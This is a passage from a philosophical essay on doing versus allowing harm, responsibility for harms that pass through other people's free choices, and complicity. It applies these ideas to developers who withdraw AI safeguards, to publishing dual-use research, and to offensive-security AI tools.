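The classification can matter a lot in practice. In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised the removal of a feeding tube from Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and classed this as letting him die. The 2005 paper objects that doctors would have let him die by not replacing an empty food bag, whereas removing the tube caused a change that led to his death. If the judges had admitted this, they would have had to explain how the case differed from active euthanasia, which they would have held illegal. The objection is fair, but it also shows how little may separate letting someone die from causing their death. It would be strange if doctors could lawfully leave the bag empty but couldn't remove the tube.

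Samuel Rickless instead treats removing a barrier as allowing harm, as Foot does on the most common reading of her. He thinks only the enemy's malice makes him seem like a killer. In his view, a firefighter who moves the net to catch five other people merely lets the first jumper die, and so does a passerby who moves it for the same reason.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* tests this explanation with two cases in which nobody is malicious. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. In one case he takes back his own net, and in the other he takes the jumper's. Taking his own net seems permissible, but taking the jumper's doesn't. His motive is the same in both cases, so malice can't be the whole explanation.

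Rickless, by contrast, says that nothing was threatening the man on the gallows before somebody pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a new harmful sequence and counts as doing harm. But in Quinn's case of the old man whose furnace nobody relit, Rickless finds an existing threat in the worsening weather and the old man's vulnerability to cold. If those are enough for a threat, it is hard to see why a noose and gravity aren't. Perhaps he could answer that the weather was getting worse while nothing on the gallows was changing, but then his account depends heavily on what counts as a threat.

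### McMahan's three factors

If neither uniform answer works, some removals must count as doing harm and others as allowing it. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan proposed distinguishing them by who provided the barrier, whether it needs more from that person, and whether it is already operating. A person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him or isn't operating yet. Otherwise he does harm.

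| Case | Did the remover provide it? | Does it sustain itself? | Is it already operating? | McMahan's rule | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy takes the net | No | Yes | No | Doing | Doing |
| Doctor unplugs the respirator | Yes | No | Yes | Allowing | Allowing |
| Donor cancels the transfer | Yes | No | No | Allowing | Allowing |
| Executioner opens his own trapdoor | Yes | Arguably no | Yes | Allowing | Doing |

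The rule also explains why the firefighter may count as allowing harm when he moves his own net. The net stands by itself, but it hasn't caught anyone yet. McMahan adds that people can act for one another or as a team, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves it. A passerby who moves it to save five people is harder to classify. Under the rule, he does harm unless he counts as acting for the firefighter, and it seems strange for the verdict to depend on that.

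The gallows case is a more serious problem for McMahan. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, holding the man up requires the continued use of the executioner's property. The rule therefore implies that the executioner merely lets the man die when he opens it, which hardly anyone would accept.

This happens because McMahan counts a barrier as needing more from its provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when the provider has nothing further to do. The 2005 paper suggests that this introduces moral judgments too early. McMahan wanted to define killing and letting die without assuming that one is easier to justify, but whether resources properly belong to someone is already a question about what he may do with them. The paper also points out that, on McMahan's view, a man who takes the fish he has bred out of his aquarium lets them die, but if a fish from the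 sea had slipped in among them, he would kill that one while letting the others die.

In another of the paper's cases, doctors give a dying patient a drug. His body adapts to it, and he will now die of shock if they stop it. The doctors provided the drug and the patient needs more of it, so by the three factors alone, stopping it would be allowing harm. But the patient would die of the shock and not of his disease, so stopping the drug looks like killing.

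Kamm's account of why letting die can be easier to justify helps with these failures. She argues that a person who is left to die loses only life he would have had through another's help, and that saving him would mean interfering with the person who would have to help. The patient on the respirator is alive only because the hospital is helping him. The man on the gallows doesn't owe his life to the trapdoor in that way, since he would be safe anywhere else. So we have to ask both who owns the barrier and whether the victim would have needed it if its owner had left him alone.

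McMahan himself was unsure how much this matters. In a passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*, an online collection of quotations, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole extra life that would be lost.

### A category between doing and allowing

Other philosophers think two categories are not enough. Matthew Hanser adds a third, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the person who takes away the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. In practice his verdicts are close to McMahan's.

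Timothy Hall calls the third category denying resources and thinks it differs morally from both of the others. Whether someone may deny a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, whereas a push is wrong regardless of who owns what. He also thinks the rules against pushing people come from rights they would have without any political system, while the rules about resources don't.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland have the most detailed proposal for a third category, which they call "enabling". Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains it with cases about a cart that injures Bill at the bottom of a hill. If Sue pushes the cart, she does harm, because she acts and a complete causal process runs from her action to Bill's injury. If the cart is already rolling and Sue doesn't put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she removes a rock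 that would have stopped the rolling cart, she enables harm, which falls between doing and allowing, because she acts but no complete process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland note that people disagree about whether removing the rock is doing or allowing, and that their answers vary with what Sue knew and how much she would have had to give up.

They then rank the three by how much a person must give up to avoid each. To use invented figures, Sue might have to lose £50,000 rather than push the cart, £10,000 rather than take away the rock, and £1,000 to put a rock in the cart's path. They argue that people who do harm or remove barriers "give rise to cost", meaning that somebody suffers harm as a result of their presence or actions. Bill could complain to Sue that he would have been fine if she hadn't been around, but not if she had merely failed to stop the cart.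 They rank pushing above removing because, they argue, people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

Woollard agrees that acting and a complete sequence both matter, but she doesn't think Barry and Øverland have explained what makes a sequence complete. When Sue pushes the cart, energy passes from her to Bill. Barry and Øverland say she also does harm if the cart is standing still at the top of the hill and she removes the rock holding its wheel, although this only releases energy already stored there. Woollard asks what these two processes have in common, and how either could cover a donation through internet banking or the passing of a law. Still, the case of the stationary cart seems to settle the gallows case. Pulling the lever, like removing the rock, releases something that had been safely at rest, so the executioner does harm no matter who owns the trapdoor.

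Woollard also criticises Barry and Øverland for grouping all removals of barriers together, whether Bob drives away Victor's car or his own. Barry and Øverland wanted to know whether rich countries contribute to poverty by negotiating unfavourable trade agreements. If such an agreement removes something that was protecting the poor, Woollard thinks one must ask who had a claim to that protection before comparing the agreement to a push or to a failure to help.

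In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), Barry replies that ownership affects how bad an act is, but not which category it belongs to. Letting someone come to harm is much worse if a rescue would be easy than if the rescuer would lose both legs, but both are cases of allowing harm. Similarly, Bob removes a barrier whichever car he drives away. Taking Victor's car is worse because it violates Victor's property rights and because Bob would lose less by leaving it there. Barry also thinks it would be odd to build something as obviously important as property rights into a distinction whose moral importance is in dispute.

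Barry seems right that a category can contain acts of very different seriousness. But this makes his ranking less useful, because someone who knows only that Bob removed a barrier knows little about how much Bob should have given up to avoid doing so. Woollard's view is also more complex than two categories suggest, because she thinks allowing harm by acting is harder to justify than allowing it by doing nothing. Many people would call it murder if a man pulled his own net from under someone jumping, to stop the heat damaging its expensive frame, but not if he had merely declined to move it there.

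Barry's test, which imagines the remover absent, can give different results depending on when the absence begins. If the firefighter had never arrived, the jumper would have died anyway, so the firefighter doesn't seem to make the jumper worse off by moving his own net. But if the firefighter had disappeared just after setting up the net, the jumper would have lived. The test therefore needs a rule for choosing the moment, and that choice raises much the same question as asking who provided the net.

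Reliance is another reason not to treat every removal of one's own barrier as allowing harm. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that removing a barrier is harder to justify than allowing harm, partly because people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that the barrier will stay. If the jumper would have waited for a ladder but jumped because he saw the net, the firefighter has a stronger reason to leave the net in place, even though he owns it.

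### A developer that withdraws its own safeguard

Suppose a company builds an AI system that could cause serious harm and runs it with a safeguard that prevents that harm. The company then switches the safeguard off, or releases the model openly so that anyone can run a copy without it. Someone dies who would have lived if the safeguard had stayed in place.

Switching off the safeguard resembles unplugging the respirator by McMahan's three factors. The company provided the safeguard, its staff and computers keep it running, and it was already operating. By these factors, the company merely allowed the death.

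That can't be right if the company also built the danger. McMahan's 1993 rule also required, in a passage the 2005 paper quotes, that the person withdrawing aid not be causally responsible for the victim's need for it. McMahan later decided that this condition wasn't strictly necessary. Suppose a man infects someone with a deadly disease, keeps the victim alive by connecting their bodies, and then disconnects himself. McMahan thinks the disconnection itself is letting die, but that it turns the earlier infection into a killing. On this view, the company is in the same position as the woman with the poisoned teapot. Even if withdrawing the safeguard only allows harm, the company thereby lets itself do harm, and it can't defend itself as a bystander could.

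The other accounts support the same conclusion. People who were safe before the company built the system don't owe their safety to its safeguard, so Kamm's reason for leniency doesn't apply. They would also be better off if the company had never existed, so the company gives rise to cost in Barry and Øverland's sense. The company is rather like someone who hauls a cart to the top of a hill, wedges a rock under the wheel and later takes the rock away. The fact that the rock was his wouldn't excuse him.

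Ownership matters more if the danger came from elsewhere. If a company offers a free tool that protects people against other companies' systems and then stops paying for it, the company looks much more like the donor who cancels the transfer. Even then, it may owe people a warning if they gave up other precautions because they reasonably expected the tool to remain available.

A company can usually turn a safeguard back on after switching it off, but after an open release it can't recall the copies other people hold. Open release also gives people the system itself, so if a user chooses to do harm with it, the company has facilitated the harm as well as removed a barrier to it. Open release isn't always wrong, since the company may not know whether anybody will come to harm, and the benefits may be large enough to justify the risk. But if the company created the danger, it needs the stronger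 justification that doing harm requires, or something close to it, even if it also owns the safeguard.

How far this reasoning applies to particular AI systems is unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued in 2023 that whether the designers and users of machines do or allow harm depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet. Such conventions might, for example, make whoever runs a copy of a model responsible for its safeguards. This could change what the public is entitled to expect of the developer, but not the fact that the developer built the system.

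## When another person's free choice causes the harm

When Carl sells the gun or gives away the hiding place, the enemy still has to decide to kill. Many people think this decision affects Carl's responsibility for the death. Some think that if the enemy's choice is free and informed, the enemy alone is responsible. Others think Carl is still responsible, but less so than if he had pulled the trigger. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, compares the enemy on these views to a resistor in an electrical circuit, because Carl's responsibility has to pass through the enemy to reach the death and is reduced or eliminated on the way.

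### The autonomy doctrine

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known legal statement of the view in *Causation in the Law*. Suppose one person starts something and a second person then brings about a harm. According to Hart and Honoré, the law normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second person's intervention was "free, deliberate and informed" and the second person either intended the harm or recklessly courted it. The rule doesn't apply if the two were acting together.

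Criminal lawyers in Britain and America call this the autonomy doctrine. According to Glanville Williams, whom Blomberg quotes, it applies only if the person who intervenes is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure that the first person created. Nobody tricked or threatened the enemy who bought the gun. But if Carl labels a poison as medicine and a nurse gives it to a patient, the nurse's choice doesn't relieve him of responsibility, because she didn't know what she was doing.

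Why should a free choice have this effect? Hart and Honoré relied on a theory of action on which a person, and not any earlier event, causes what he freely does. Sanford Kadish, another legal scholar, similarly argued that in criminal law nobody can be said to cause a voluntary action. If that is right, Carl's sale didn't cause the shooting, and his responsibility for the sale can't extend to the death by way of causation. (The law can still punish many helpers, but it does so under separate rules about complicity.)

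Joel Feinberg rejected this picture of human action in *Causing Voluntary Actions*, arguing that one person can cause another to act voluntarily. Everyday life seems to support him. If Carl asks a stranger the way to the station and she tells him, his question is surely among the causes of her answer, though she could have ignored him. Feinberg also insisted that there is no such thing as vicarious guilt. So even if Carl helped cause the shooting, he doesn't take on the enemy's malice, and any blame he deserves must come from his own reasons for selling the gun.

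Kadish admitted that it is "a bit mysterious" where we get the idea that a second person's choice matters so much. Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from Samuel Scheffler, writes that the idea remains "an intuition in search of a foundation". It may still be true, but the lack of a foundation is a reason to test it with everything else held fixed.

### Stringer, Omar and Mouzone

Blomberg does this with two cases, whose characters come loosely from the television series *The Wire*. In both, Stringer wants Mouzone dead.

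- In Lone Killer, Stringer tracks Mouzone down, aims a handgun at him and pulls the trigger, knowing that there is a 0.8 chance that Mouzone will die. He does.
- In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of a notorious robber called Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer also knows Omar well enough to see that, if he hears the truth, there is a 0.8 chance that Mouzone will die at his hands. Stringer tells him. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

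Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing in Testimony as in Lone Killer. The argument has four premises:

1. Stringer is responsible for what he directly controls, which is bending his finger in Lone Killer and moving his lips and tongue in Testimony. Each time he acts freely, for motives of his own, and understands what he is doing and why it matters morally.
2. If someone is responsible for an act, and it causes an outcome in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, then he is responsible for the outcome too.
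3. Blame extends to outcomes in the same way. If someone deserves blame for an act at least partly because he intended and foresaw its result, and the result comes about roughly as planned, then he deserves blame for the result.
4. Bending his finger and telling Omar the truth are both wrong in the circumstances, both show Stringer's ill will towards Mouzone, and both cause the death as he planned.

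So Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Blomberg uses "fully" to mean that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar can be fully to blame as well, since blame isn't a fixed amount that the two men have to share.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, he no longer controls what happens, and a bird might fly into the path of the bullet. So the premise doesn't favour the shooting, though a gunman may appear to control the death in a way that a talker doesn't. Some philosophers conclude that people are responsible only for what they directly control, and so would reject the premise. On their view, Stringer isn't responsible for Mouzone's death in either case, so the two cases still match.

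Blomberg allows for some differences between using Omar and using a handgun. Stringer may have done Omar a further wrong by turning him into a murderer. And if Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality.

### Could Omar's freedom let Stringer off?

The most direct objection is that a free decision has no outside cause, so the fourth premise is false. Blomberg finds this view implausible, since it would make asking for directions pointless. Even philosophers who think that free choices are undetermined can say that Stringer influenced Omar without forcing him. Suppose Stringer had poisoned Mouzone's food and Omar had the only antidote. It would be up to Omar whether Mouzone lived, but if he withheld the antidote, Stringer's poison would still have caused the death. The comparison slightly favors Blomberg, because Omar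 only allows the death by poison but carries out the shooting himself. Still, it shows that Stringer's act can be a cause of a death that is also up to Omar.

Another objection is that Stringer is responsible only in a second-class way, for the outcome that Omar killed somebody and not for the killing itself. People sometimes compare him to a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash comes from his earlier decision to drink. Blomberg replies that the usual drunk driver deserves less blame than a murderer because he was reckless, not because his responsibility comes from an earlier choice. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, nobody would think the drinking made it less bad.

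Fred Dretske and Marius Usher raise a better objection, about control. A fired bullet cannot turn back, but Omar might notice a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Small changes in the circumstances would have saved Mouzone in Testimony but not in Lone Killer, and perhaps a person is responsible only for results he brings about more reliably than in Testimony. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias go further and assign responsibility only to the most reliable cause of the result, normally Omar.

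Blomberg points out that people aren't always less reliable than guns. Omar's taste for revenge may be very stable, and subordinates in a criminal gang usually do as they are told. But he also thinks that reliability isn't what matters. Someone who killed people with contraptions so complicated that a hundred things could go wrong would still be a murderer. Alfred Mele imagines a supremely intelligent being called Diana, who designs an embryo so that it will grow into a man who freely does a particular thing thirty years later. If Diana planned a killing this way, the killing would depend on an enormous number of details, but because she knew them all, she would surely be to blame for it.

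Ordinary people lack Diana's foresight and can predict what happens only fairly reliably, so the objectors are right that control matters in practice. But Blomberg has set the chance of death at 0.8 in both cases, and Stringer knows it. If his knowledge and the odds are the same, it is hard to see why the number of ways things might have gone differently should make him less to blame.

Blomberg says he knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in Testimony. If Stringer had fooled Omar with fabricated evidence that Mouzone was the murderer, an American court could convict him of instigating murder, and a German court could convict him as a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator". Yet Stringer might foresee the result just as clearly, and want it just as much, whether he told Omar the truth or lied.

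Blomberg accepts that the autonomy doctrine may be good policy. Courts judge after the fact and can't easily find out what Stringer foresaw when he spoke. Lies, threats and orders are evidence that someone wanted a crime and had some control over it, whereas telling the truth usually isn't. One might add that people need to be able to report crimes without fear of prosecution if somebody takes revenge. These are good reasons for the law to let Stringer go, but they don't make him any less to blame.

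### From intention to carelessness

Blomberg's conclusion is about the blame due to someone who intends the harm. It doesn't follow that making it more likely that another person will kill is always as hard to justify as killing. Neither of Stringer's acts has any justification, so they can't show how much it would take to justify each. The same is true of the drownings of the two cousins.

A test of justification needs an act that does some good. Suppose a woman's testimony would save five innocent people from execution, but she foresees that Omar will be in court and will probably kill Mouzone when he hears it. She doesn't want this, and the police won't protect Mouzone. Many people would probably say she may testify. Far fewer would say she may drive over Mouzone on her way to court, even if there were no other route and the odds of his death were the same. If these judgments are right,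 Omar's free choice can affect what she may do, even though it gave Stringer no excuse. A consequentialist would deny any moral difference between the testimony and the driving.

The first person's responsibility also changes as their state of mind becomes less sinister. In a case from Bazargan-Forward, someone lends a friend a car, knowing that she wants it for an illegal drag race, and the friend hits a pedestrian. The lender foresaw the race but didn't intend anyone to get hurt. In another case, a man is reckless: too lazy to dispose of his gun collection, he throws the guns out of his car window one at a time as he drives through a high-crime area, and a criminal uses one to commit a murder. In a case of negligence, a construction worker leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property.

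Followers of the autonomy doctrine can treat all of these cases alike. Williams's conditions concern whether the racer, the murderer and the vandal chose freely and knew what they were doing, and all three did. It makes no difference whether the earlier person was malicious or merely forgetful. For Blomberg, by contrast, everything depends on what the earlier person intended and could foresee. He thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrongdoing is plausibly responsible for it, but less than fully to blame. On his view, the gun dumper is less to blame than Stringer because he was reckless rather than murderous, not because somebody else fired the gun.

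Ordinary judgments of negligence seem to favour Blomberg. In one of his examples, Mouzone's bodyguard, Lamar, falls asleep at his post and so lets a killer in. It would be natural to tell Lamar that the death is his fault. People hire bodyguards to protect them from others who choose to do harm, so the killer's free choice does not seem to make Lamar's carelessness irrelevant.

Still, many people seem to feel that carelessness about what other people may do is less serious than carelessness about nature. Bazargan-Forward tests this by changing the bulldozer case. The worker now forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into somebody's property. If the damage and the odds are the same, it is not obvious why forgetting the brake should be worse than forgetting the keys. Bazargan-Forward leaves that question open, but thinks the worker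 who left the keys must compensate the owners if the vandal escapes. As with the steamship in Duluth, who owes compensation doesn't depend only on who deserves the most blame.

The feeling that direct harm is worse probably comes partly from the odds. Kadish noted that a harm becomes less likely if it needs a second person's action. To use invented numbers, suppose selling a gun creates a 50% chance that the buyer will shoot at someone, and each shot has an 80% chance of killing. The sale then carries a 40% risk of death, and the shot an 80% risk. It is reasonable to think the shot is worse for that reason.

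But the person further from the harm sometimes creates the greater risk. A rifle left in the street can illustrate the figures Bazargan-Forward gives for such a case. There is a 95% chance that an expert will pick it up and shoot, and a 95% chance that he will then kill someone. There is a 5% chance that a very poor shot will find it instead, and a 5% chance that he will then kill someone. The poor shot finds it, fires and kills someone. Leaving the rifle there carried a risk of death of about 90%, while firing it carried a risk of 5%. If people still think the shooter did something worse, they need a reason other than the risk.

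### Does distance reduce responsibility?

Adam Hosein defends a more moderate view than the autonomy doctrine. He asks whether it can be permissible in war to kill civilians who contribute to an unjust attack, for instance by making the weapons. He proposes that a person is less responsible for a harm when more people's choices come between him and the harm, and when those choices are freer. Someone who lends a gun to a would-be murderer is only one step away, so the victim may still kill the lender if there is no other way to survive. Most civilians are many steps away, and Hosein thinks their responsibility is too small to make killing them permissible.

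A published reply tests this with an example. Ten people find a small fire that is about to burn out in a house. They know the owner is trapped inside, and they decide to make the fire bigger. They stand in a line and pass logs along it, and the person at the end throws them on. The owner can save her life only by killing one of the ten. If Hosein is right, each person is a little less responsible than the next person closer to the fire, and if the line were long enough, she might not be permitted to kill those furthest from it. If they had instead stood in a circle and each thrown logs on the fire, nobody would be further away than anyone else. It seems absurd that she may kill a particular person if the group stands in a circle but not if they stand in a line.

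Hosein could answer that these ten people are carrying out a joint plan, and that distance matters only when people aren't acting together. The reply offers another case for this, similar to Carl giving away the hiding place. A man discovers that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman in their attic, and he is about to tell the Nazi authorities. He has no part in their operation, and a long series of officials would have to act before anyone killed her. Yet if she can stop him only by killing him, surely she may.

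This is convincing about the informer, but he knows who will die and roughly how, and a worker in a weapons factory usually doesn't. The reply accepts that people further from a harm can often foresee it less clearly, and suggests that this is what Hosein's supporters are noticing. But adding people doesn't always make a result harder to foresee. Four runners in a relay are more likely to get the baton to the finish line than one exhausted runner. So distance is at best a rough sign of what a person could have foreseen, and when we already know that, distance seems to explain little more.

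### What the vandal does to the worker

Most of this debate is about whether the vandal's choice makes the worker's conduct less bad. Bazargan-Forward thinks that choice makes the vandal's own conduct worse.

The worker might be at home, watching the site on a security camera, when he remembers the keys and sees the vandal walking up to the bulldozer. If she walks away, his mistake will have done no harm, but if she takes the bulldozer, he will have contributed to wrecking somebody's property, and the owners may be entitled to make him pay. Which of these happens is up to her. He never had the same control over her, because leaving the keys only gave her an opportunity to steal and couldn't make her do it.

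Bazargan-Forward concludes that the vandal wrongs the owners by damaging their property, and also wrongs the worker by using his mistake for a purpose he rejects and so making him liable for the results. People have a claim not to be used like this. The vandal still wrongs the worker even though the worker could have avoided the problem by taking the keys home. Similarly, a woman who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood to buy an ice cream knows that somebody may mug her, but that doesn't make the mugging any less wrong.

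This could affect what others may do to stop the vandal. Suppose they can stop her only by breaking her wrist, and saving the property isn't quite important enough on its own to justify that. Stopping her would also save the worker from becoming liable, and Bazargan-Forward thinks this further benefit might be enough to justify breaking her wrist.

The man who threw his guns out of the car is a harder case, because it sounds strange to say that the murderer wronged him. Bazargan-Forward answers that the murderer did wrong him, but that the man can't complain without hypocrisy, given how little he cared about anyone's safety. That may be true, but it also suggests that the second wrong is sometimes very small compared with what the murderer did to his victim.

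The argument also works only if the earlier person didn't want the harm. Omar doesn't wrong Stringer by killing Mouzone, since Stringer hoped he would. If either of them has a complaint against the other, it is Omar, because Stringer set out to make him a murderer. So Bazargan-Forward may have explained why a vandal is worse than a careless worker, but hasn't given careless or malicious people an excuse, and doesn't claim to have.

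### Publishing research that others can misuse

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both good and harmful ends. Scientists who publish it seldom want anyone to misuse it, so few are in Stringer's position. A scientist who knows that somebody plans to misuse the work is more like the person who lent the car. One who should have thought of the possible misuse but didn't is more like the worker who left the keys.

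Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on software that writes text. Only 23 people on a mailing list of 400 to 500 replied, so the answers can't represent the field. Two respondents couldn't see the point of asking, and one of them wrote that matches, hammers and kitchen sinks have harmful uses too, if one is creative enough. The paper also quotes an influential article by Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit, who thought that researchers may not be "directly" responsible for the unintended consequences of their work but can still acknowledge how it enables questionable practices.

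The remark about hammers is partly right, because if a scientist were to blame whenever she could imagine a misuse, nobody could publish anything. Bazargan-Forward's conditions for contributing to harm through another person are stricter. The first person's act must significantly raise the chance that the second will do the harmful thing, the second must need that act in order to do it, and the first must know this or be in a position to know it. Selling one more hammer hardly changes anything because hammers are so common, but a paper can give people a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack.

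The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility usually requires some grasp of the possible consequences. But a scientist needn't know who will misuse her work, or when. The man with the guns had no idea who would die, and that hardly excuses him. It seems enough that the scientist could foresee the kind of harm and had reason to think it a real possibility.

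She can't rely on her good intentions either. Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that asking what researchers intended leaves out most of the ethical problem. For example, people developed contact tracing tools during the Covid pandemic to protect public health, but the tools also raised worries about long-term surveillance. Williams-Jones would rather ask who can notice such risks and what they can do about them. Researchers know most about how they produced the work and what could go wrong with it. Institutions and funders decide what to reward, and governments often regulate a technology only once it is in use. None of them controls the whole process, but that doesn't reduce their individual responsibilities.

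Scientists owe more precaution when the risk is greater. Williams-Jones thinks that greater risks justify stronger oversight, but that too much caution would stifle research. The people van Miltenburg surveyed suggested sending research proposals to ethics boards, describing a system's risks in the paper, labelling machine-written text, and building systems that refuse certain requests. They also suggested releasing work openly so that others could check it, though this may make the work easier to misuse. A scientist could reasonably release most work openly but withhold the parts that would most help an attacker.

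*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) discusses a field where this conflict is severe. Penetration testers break into computer systems, usually with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. AI tools can now do much of this by themselves, and their developers often publish them.

Happe and colleagues hold the user mainly responsible. Someone who delegates a task remains responsible for the foreseeable results and can't pass that responsibility to the tool's maker, at least if the maker didn't hide anything malicious in it. But they don't think this clears the maker. They draw on a proposal by Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, for cases in which many agents together cause something bad although none of them did anything wrong. Alice and Bob may intend different things that combine to cause a harm neither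 intended. If responsibility required intention, nobody would be responsible for the harm. Floridi proposes that everyone who causally contributed should bear full responsibility, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override this. He takes the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule that can make someone pay for damage without being at fault.

On this proposal, full responsibility could extend to the developers and researchers behind a security tool, though this isn't the same as full blame. Floridi is more interested in preventing harm and improving conditions for those affected than in punishing individuals, so his "responsibility" is more about who must help put things right than about what Stringer deserves. His proposal also fits malicious users badly, since it is about harm that arises from morally neutral acts, and using a tool to attack a hospital isn't neutral.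 Happe and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they set malicious hackers aside on the grounds that such people ignore ethical codes anyway. But those are the users whose free choices might seem to relieve the maker of responsibility.

Happe and colleagues consider what a maker could have foreseen. Suppose she builds a tool with the best safeguards available. Later somebody swaps the AI model inside it for a more capable one, which gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted. She still contributed causally to any harm that follows, and may have duties that come with her role, but they think the case for blaming her is much weaker. Blaming her would hold her to a standard she could not have met when she did the work.

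This seems right, but it protects only makers who took care, and some familiar precautions don't work well against a user who means harm. A researcher who finds a single flaw in a program can tell the company privately and wait for it to fix the flaw before publishing. But there is no one company to warn about a tool that searches for flaws in general. Requiring a human to approve each step helps honest users avoid accidents, but a criminal will approve the attack. Happe and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require an assessment of possible misuse with each submission. It would cover whether the work helps defenders more than attackers, what safeguards it has, how easily others could use it, and whether anyone could undo its release. They also recommend that makers of AI models with offensive abilities check who their customers are and provide access through a service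 they can monitor, rather than releasing the models for anyone to copy.

If an author takes such steps and has good reason to think that publishing will help defenders more than attackers, she may be justified in publishing even though she foresees some misuse. The blame for an attack then falls on the attacker. If she ignores an obvious danger, the attacker is to blame for the attack and she is to blame for her recklessness, and his malice doesn't reduce her blame.

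What counts as an obvious danger can change quickly. Researchers have often defended publishing by saying that their prototypes were too weak for real criminals to use. Happe and colleagues think that recent progress in AI has weakened this defence. Cochise, a tool two of them built, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when newer AI models became available. An author who publishes a weak tool today can predict that someone will put a better model in it, even if she can't predict how that model will get round the tool's safeguards.

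## Complicity: taking part in another's wrongdoing

Suppose Carl sells the enemy the gun knowing he wants it for a murder, and the enemy commits the murder. If the sale helped to cause the death, Carl may already be responsible for it, as Blomberg thinks Stringer is when Omar shoots Mouzone. Calling Carl complicit suggests that he also shares in the enemy's wrong, and it isn't obvious that this adds anything.

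Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks we usually don't need a separate idea of complicity to explain responsibility for harm done through others. On this view, as on Blomberg's, a man who gets a friend to kill is responsible on the same basis as one who uses an equally unreliable machine to kill, because each culpably did something that caused a death. Philosophers need a separate idea of complicity only if people can share responsibility for a wrong without having made a difference to it.

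### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of a book first published in 2000, thinks people can be responsible for a harm even if their own part in it made no difference. His example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which started a firestorm and killed up to 25,000 people. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not. If each man is responsible only for the difference he made, none of them seems responsible for the firestorm.

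Kutz holds every participant accountable for it, because each intended to do his part in the raid. He calls this a participatory intention. In his view, anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do is accountable for that wrong, whatever difference he makes. Kutz means this only as a test of whether someone must answer for the wrong at all, so it doesn't follow that each airman is as guilty as if he had burned the city alone. According to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz also accepts that people who directly cause a harm are accountable in a special way, and treats complicity as an additional form of accountability.

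In *Complicity and causality*, John Gardner (2006) holds that complicity requires a causal contribution. He starts from Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man may let the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner can't see how a wrong could come through somebody who had no effect on it.

Gardner distinguishes an accomplice from a principal, the person who commits the wrong, by saying that an accomplice contributes through what the principal does. If a parent goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food, the parent kills the child. If the parent fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer and the parent is at most an accomplice. Bazargan-Forward doubts that the distinction matters much morally. Someone who pays another person to tell a lie hasn't lied, but what he has done is about as bad. Gardner could agree,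 since he is mainly concerned with what each person has to justify. The liar must justify the lie, and the person who paid must justify paying for it.

The hard cases for Gardner involve help that the principal didn't need. Suppose someone lends a burglar tools, and the burglar uses them but would have got in without them. The number of burglaries is the same either way. Gardner replies that the lender added a burglary to which she contributed and removed one to which she wouldn't have. These don't cancel out, because she is answerable only for the first. She could justify her help by citing the burglary she removed only if she had lent the tools in order to prevent it, which she didn't. He says much the same about an arms dealer who points out that somebody else would have made the sale.

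This shows that unnecessary help can still need justifying, but it doesn't explain what makes such help a causal contribution. Kaiserman (2021) tries to do so in *Against Accomplice Liability*. On his account, events jointly cause an outcome if together they were enough for it in the circumstances and none of them was redundant. Each of them is then a cause, even if the outcome might have happened without it. Suppose three people vote unanimously for a new head of department. Any two of their votes would have been enough, so each vote is a cause of the result, although the candidate would still have won if one of the three had voted the other way.

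He applies this to an American case from 1894, State v. Tally. Four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man. Tally told the telegraph operator there not to deliver a message warning the man, and the brothers shot him dead. The court held Tally to be an accomplice even though nobody could prove that the warning would have saved the man. It was enough that Tally had taken away "a single chance of life". On Kaiserman's account, the brothers' determination may not have been sufficient for the death while the man still had a chance to escape, so Tally's order contributed to causing the death.

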